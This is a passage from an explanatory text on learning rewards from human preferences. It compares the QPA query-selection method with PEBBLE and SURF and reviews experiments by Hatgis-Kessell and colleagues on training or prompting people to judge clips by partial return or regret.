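Hu and colleagues justify the focus on recent behaviour with a simple bound. Suppose the learned reward is wrong by at most ε on average in the situations the current policy encounters, and the software's value estimates add an average error of at most α. The total error in the policy's estimated action values is then at most

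ε / (1 − γ) + α

where γ is the discount factor. Errors elsewhere do not appear in the bound. But it applies only to judging the current policy, and gives no assurance about a better action that the policy has never tried.

They compared QPA with PEBBLE and with SURF, which also trains the reward model on its own confident predictions. The table shows some of their results, as means and standard deviations over five training runs. The first three rows are returns, and the last two are success rates in percent.

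| Task (number of queries) | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking (100) | 389 ± 163 | 611 ± 171 | 803 ± 133 | 949 ± 22 |
| Four-legged running (1,000) | 410 ± 114 | 431 ± 94 | 496 ± 139 | 660 ± 129 |
| Humanoid standing (10,000) | 385 ± 124 | 333 ± 166 | 467 ± 32 | 503 ± 86 |
| Unlocking a door (2,000) | 74 ± 38 | 51 ± 38 | 80 ± 38 | 100 ± 0 |
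| Opening a drawer (3,000) | 58 ± 41 | 47 ± 43 | 65 ± 43 | 92 ± 17 |

QPA has the highest average of the three preference-based methods in all 15 of the paper's combinations of task and number of queries. Its small leads on the door and drawer tasks could easily be chance, since there were only five runs. The walking result is much clearer. Changing only the choice of clips also improved PEBBLE considerably on three walking and running tasks. QPA did worse when 20% or 50% of the queries came from the full archive instead.

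#### What recent clips can and cannot fix

Using recent clips keeps the behaviour policy close to the learned policy, which reduces the need to reweight old data with a method like the one OCRM applies to language models. It also helps when viewers expect the driver on screen to continue, because their answers then concern a driver much like the current one. But recent clips don't show who will act after the clip ends, so viewers who imagine an expert taking over will still do so.

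The experiments cannot test either effect on people because a script chose between the clips in each pair. It always chose the clip with the higher total true reward, so its preferences followed partial return, without choice noise.

Using only recent clips could cause a problem with real people that doesn't appear with this script. Clips from one policy tend to become more alike as training settles, which makes them harder to compare. When the gap between two clips is 0.5, the script always picks the better one, while a person with β = 1 picks it only 62% of the time. A designer could reduce this problem by using information gain to choose among the recent clips, although QPA itself chooses among them at random.

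### Changing how people judge

Instead of fitting the model to people, a designer can try to make people answer as the model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of doing this in the delivery game:

- **Showing the scores.** The screen displayed each clip's partial return or regret. This is impractical outside an experiment, because calculating the scores requires the true reward.
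- **Training.** People learned to calculate "score so far" (partial return) or "biggest possible final score" (partial return plus the best total still available). They then practised comparing clips, with feedback.
- **Rewording the question.** Only the text above the clips changed.

The table shows the percentage of people's answers that matched an error-free version of the target model. Each group had about 40 people in the experiment where the researchers showed the scores, and nine or ten in the other experiments.

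| Change | Target model | Control group | Changed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores shown | Partial return | 48.6 | 75.3 |
| Scores shown | Regret | 55.9 | 75.8 |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7 | 75.5 |
| Training | Regret | 68.8 | 75.4 |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0 | 86.3 |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| Rewording | Partial return | 54.8 | 65.2 |
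| Rewording | Regret | 69.9 | 68.7 |

The effects are larger for partial return, partly because the control groups already answered more in line with regret. Training towards regret had no effect in the new game, which had a space theme and different rewards. People in that group found it harder to stay focused and rated themselves worse at calculating the score, so the researchers suspect mental fatigue.

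Some of the training experiment's effect may come from the wording of the question, because trained people saw "which path has the highest score so far?" or its regret equivalent, while the control group saw "Which path do you prefer?". The results also apply only to people who understood the game well. The researchers excluded 19 of 49 people from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the rewording experiment, mostly for failing a comprehension quiz or choosing the worst possible outcome.

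#### When rewording had the wrong effect

In the version with random tunnels, the question "Which path reflects better decision-making?" was meant to move answers towards regret, but agreement with regret fell, though not significantly, from 65.9% to 61.2%. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to favour the change in expected return, but it shifted answers significantly towards regret. Agreement with the change in expected return rose only from 67.8% to 69.4%, which was not significant.

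The significance test treated all answers as independent, although only ten people answered each question and each person's answers tend to be similar. A few people with unusual habits could have produced the shift. Whether or not they did, designers should test a new wording before relying on it.

#### Whether better agreement means better rewards

In most of the experiments, the changed groups' answers also led to near-optimal policies more often than the control groups' answers did. Training people to use partial return was an exception. Their answers matched the model much better, but the learned policies were comparatively poor. The data contained too few clips in which the game ended early, so the learner could not determine the constant added to every step's reward. Adding 50 artificial answers about such clips improved the results.

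A designer could also collect answers under both models. In an example from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, answers based on partial return reveal that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and answers based on regret reveal that buying the ticket was a bad decision. Together, these answers contain more information than either alone.

#### Does training change the preference itself?

Someone who learns to answer by a rule may report what the rule implies instead of what they want. Their answers would then fit the model better without helping the learning algorithm infer their goals.

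Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they aim to change how people turn their reward function into answers, not the reward function itself. In the earlier example of the two junction clips, a passenger who looks ahead prefers J1. After being trained to count only what happens on screen, the same passenger would call the clips equal. The passenger would still want the same trip, and a learner that assumes partial return would interpret the answer correctly.

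They also consider whether the training merely taught people the game's rewards more thoroughly. If so, they argue, the same group's answers should have fitted both models best. Instead, in the main experiments, each group's answers fitted its own target model best. This answers that concern well, but it does not show that training would leave people's own goals unchanged, because the researchers assigned the rewards and participants didn't need to consult their own goals.

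On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people trained to use partial return rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for those trained to use regret. In the new game, people followed the partial return rule in 86% of their answers but rated their agreement with it at only 4.8. People can evidently apply a rule consistently while doubting it. If the rule leaves out something they care about, their answers will too, and a close fit between the model and those answers will hide the omission.

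Untrained people's answers also reflect more than their preferences. The question "Which path do you prefer?" leaves each person to decide what to judge, but the learner assumes that they all judged the same thing. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would shape a learning system. Designers can therefore either state instructions, which they can test, or guess how people interpreted the question.

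An experiment with people's own goals could test whether training changes only how they express those goals. Researchers could train one group to judge by partial return and another by regret, then learn a reward for each person using the preference model that matches their training. If training changes only expression, the two groups should be equally satisfied with the resulting policies, and at least as satisfied as untrained people.
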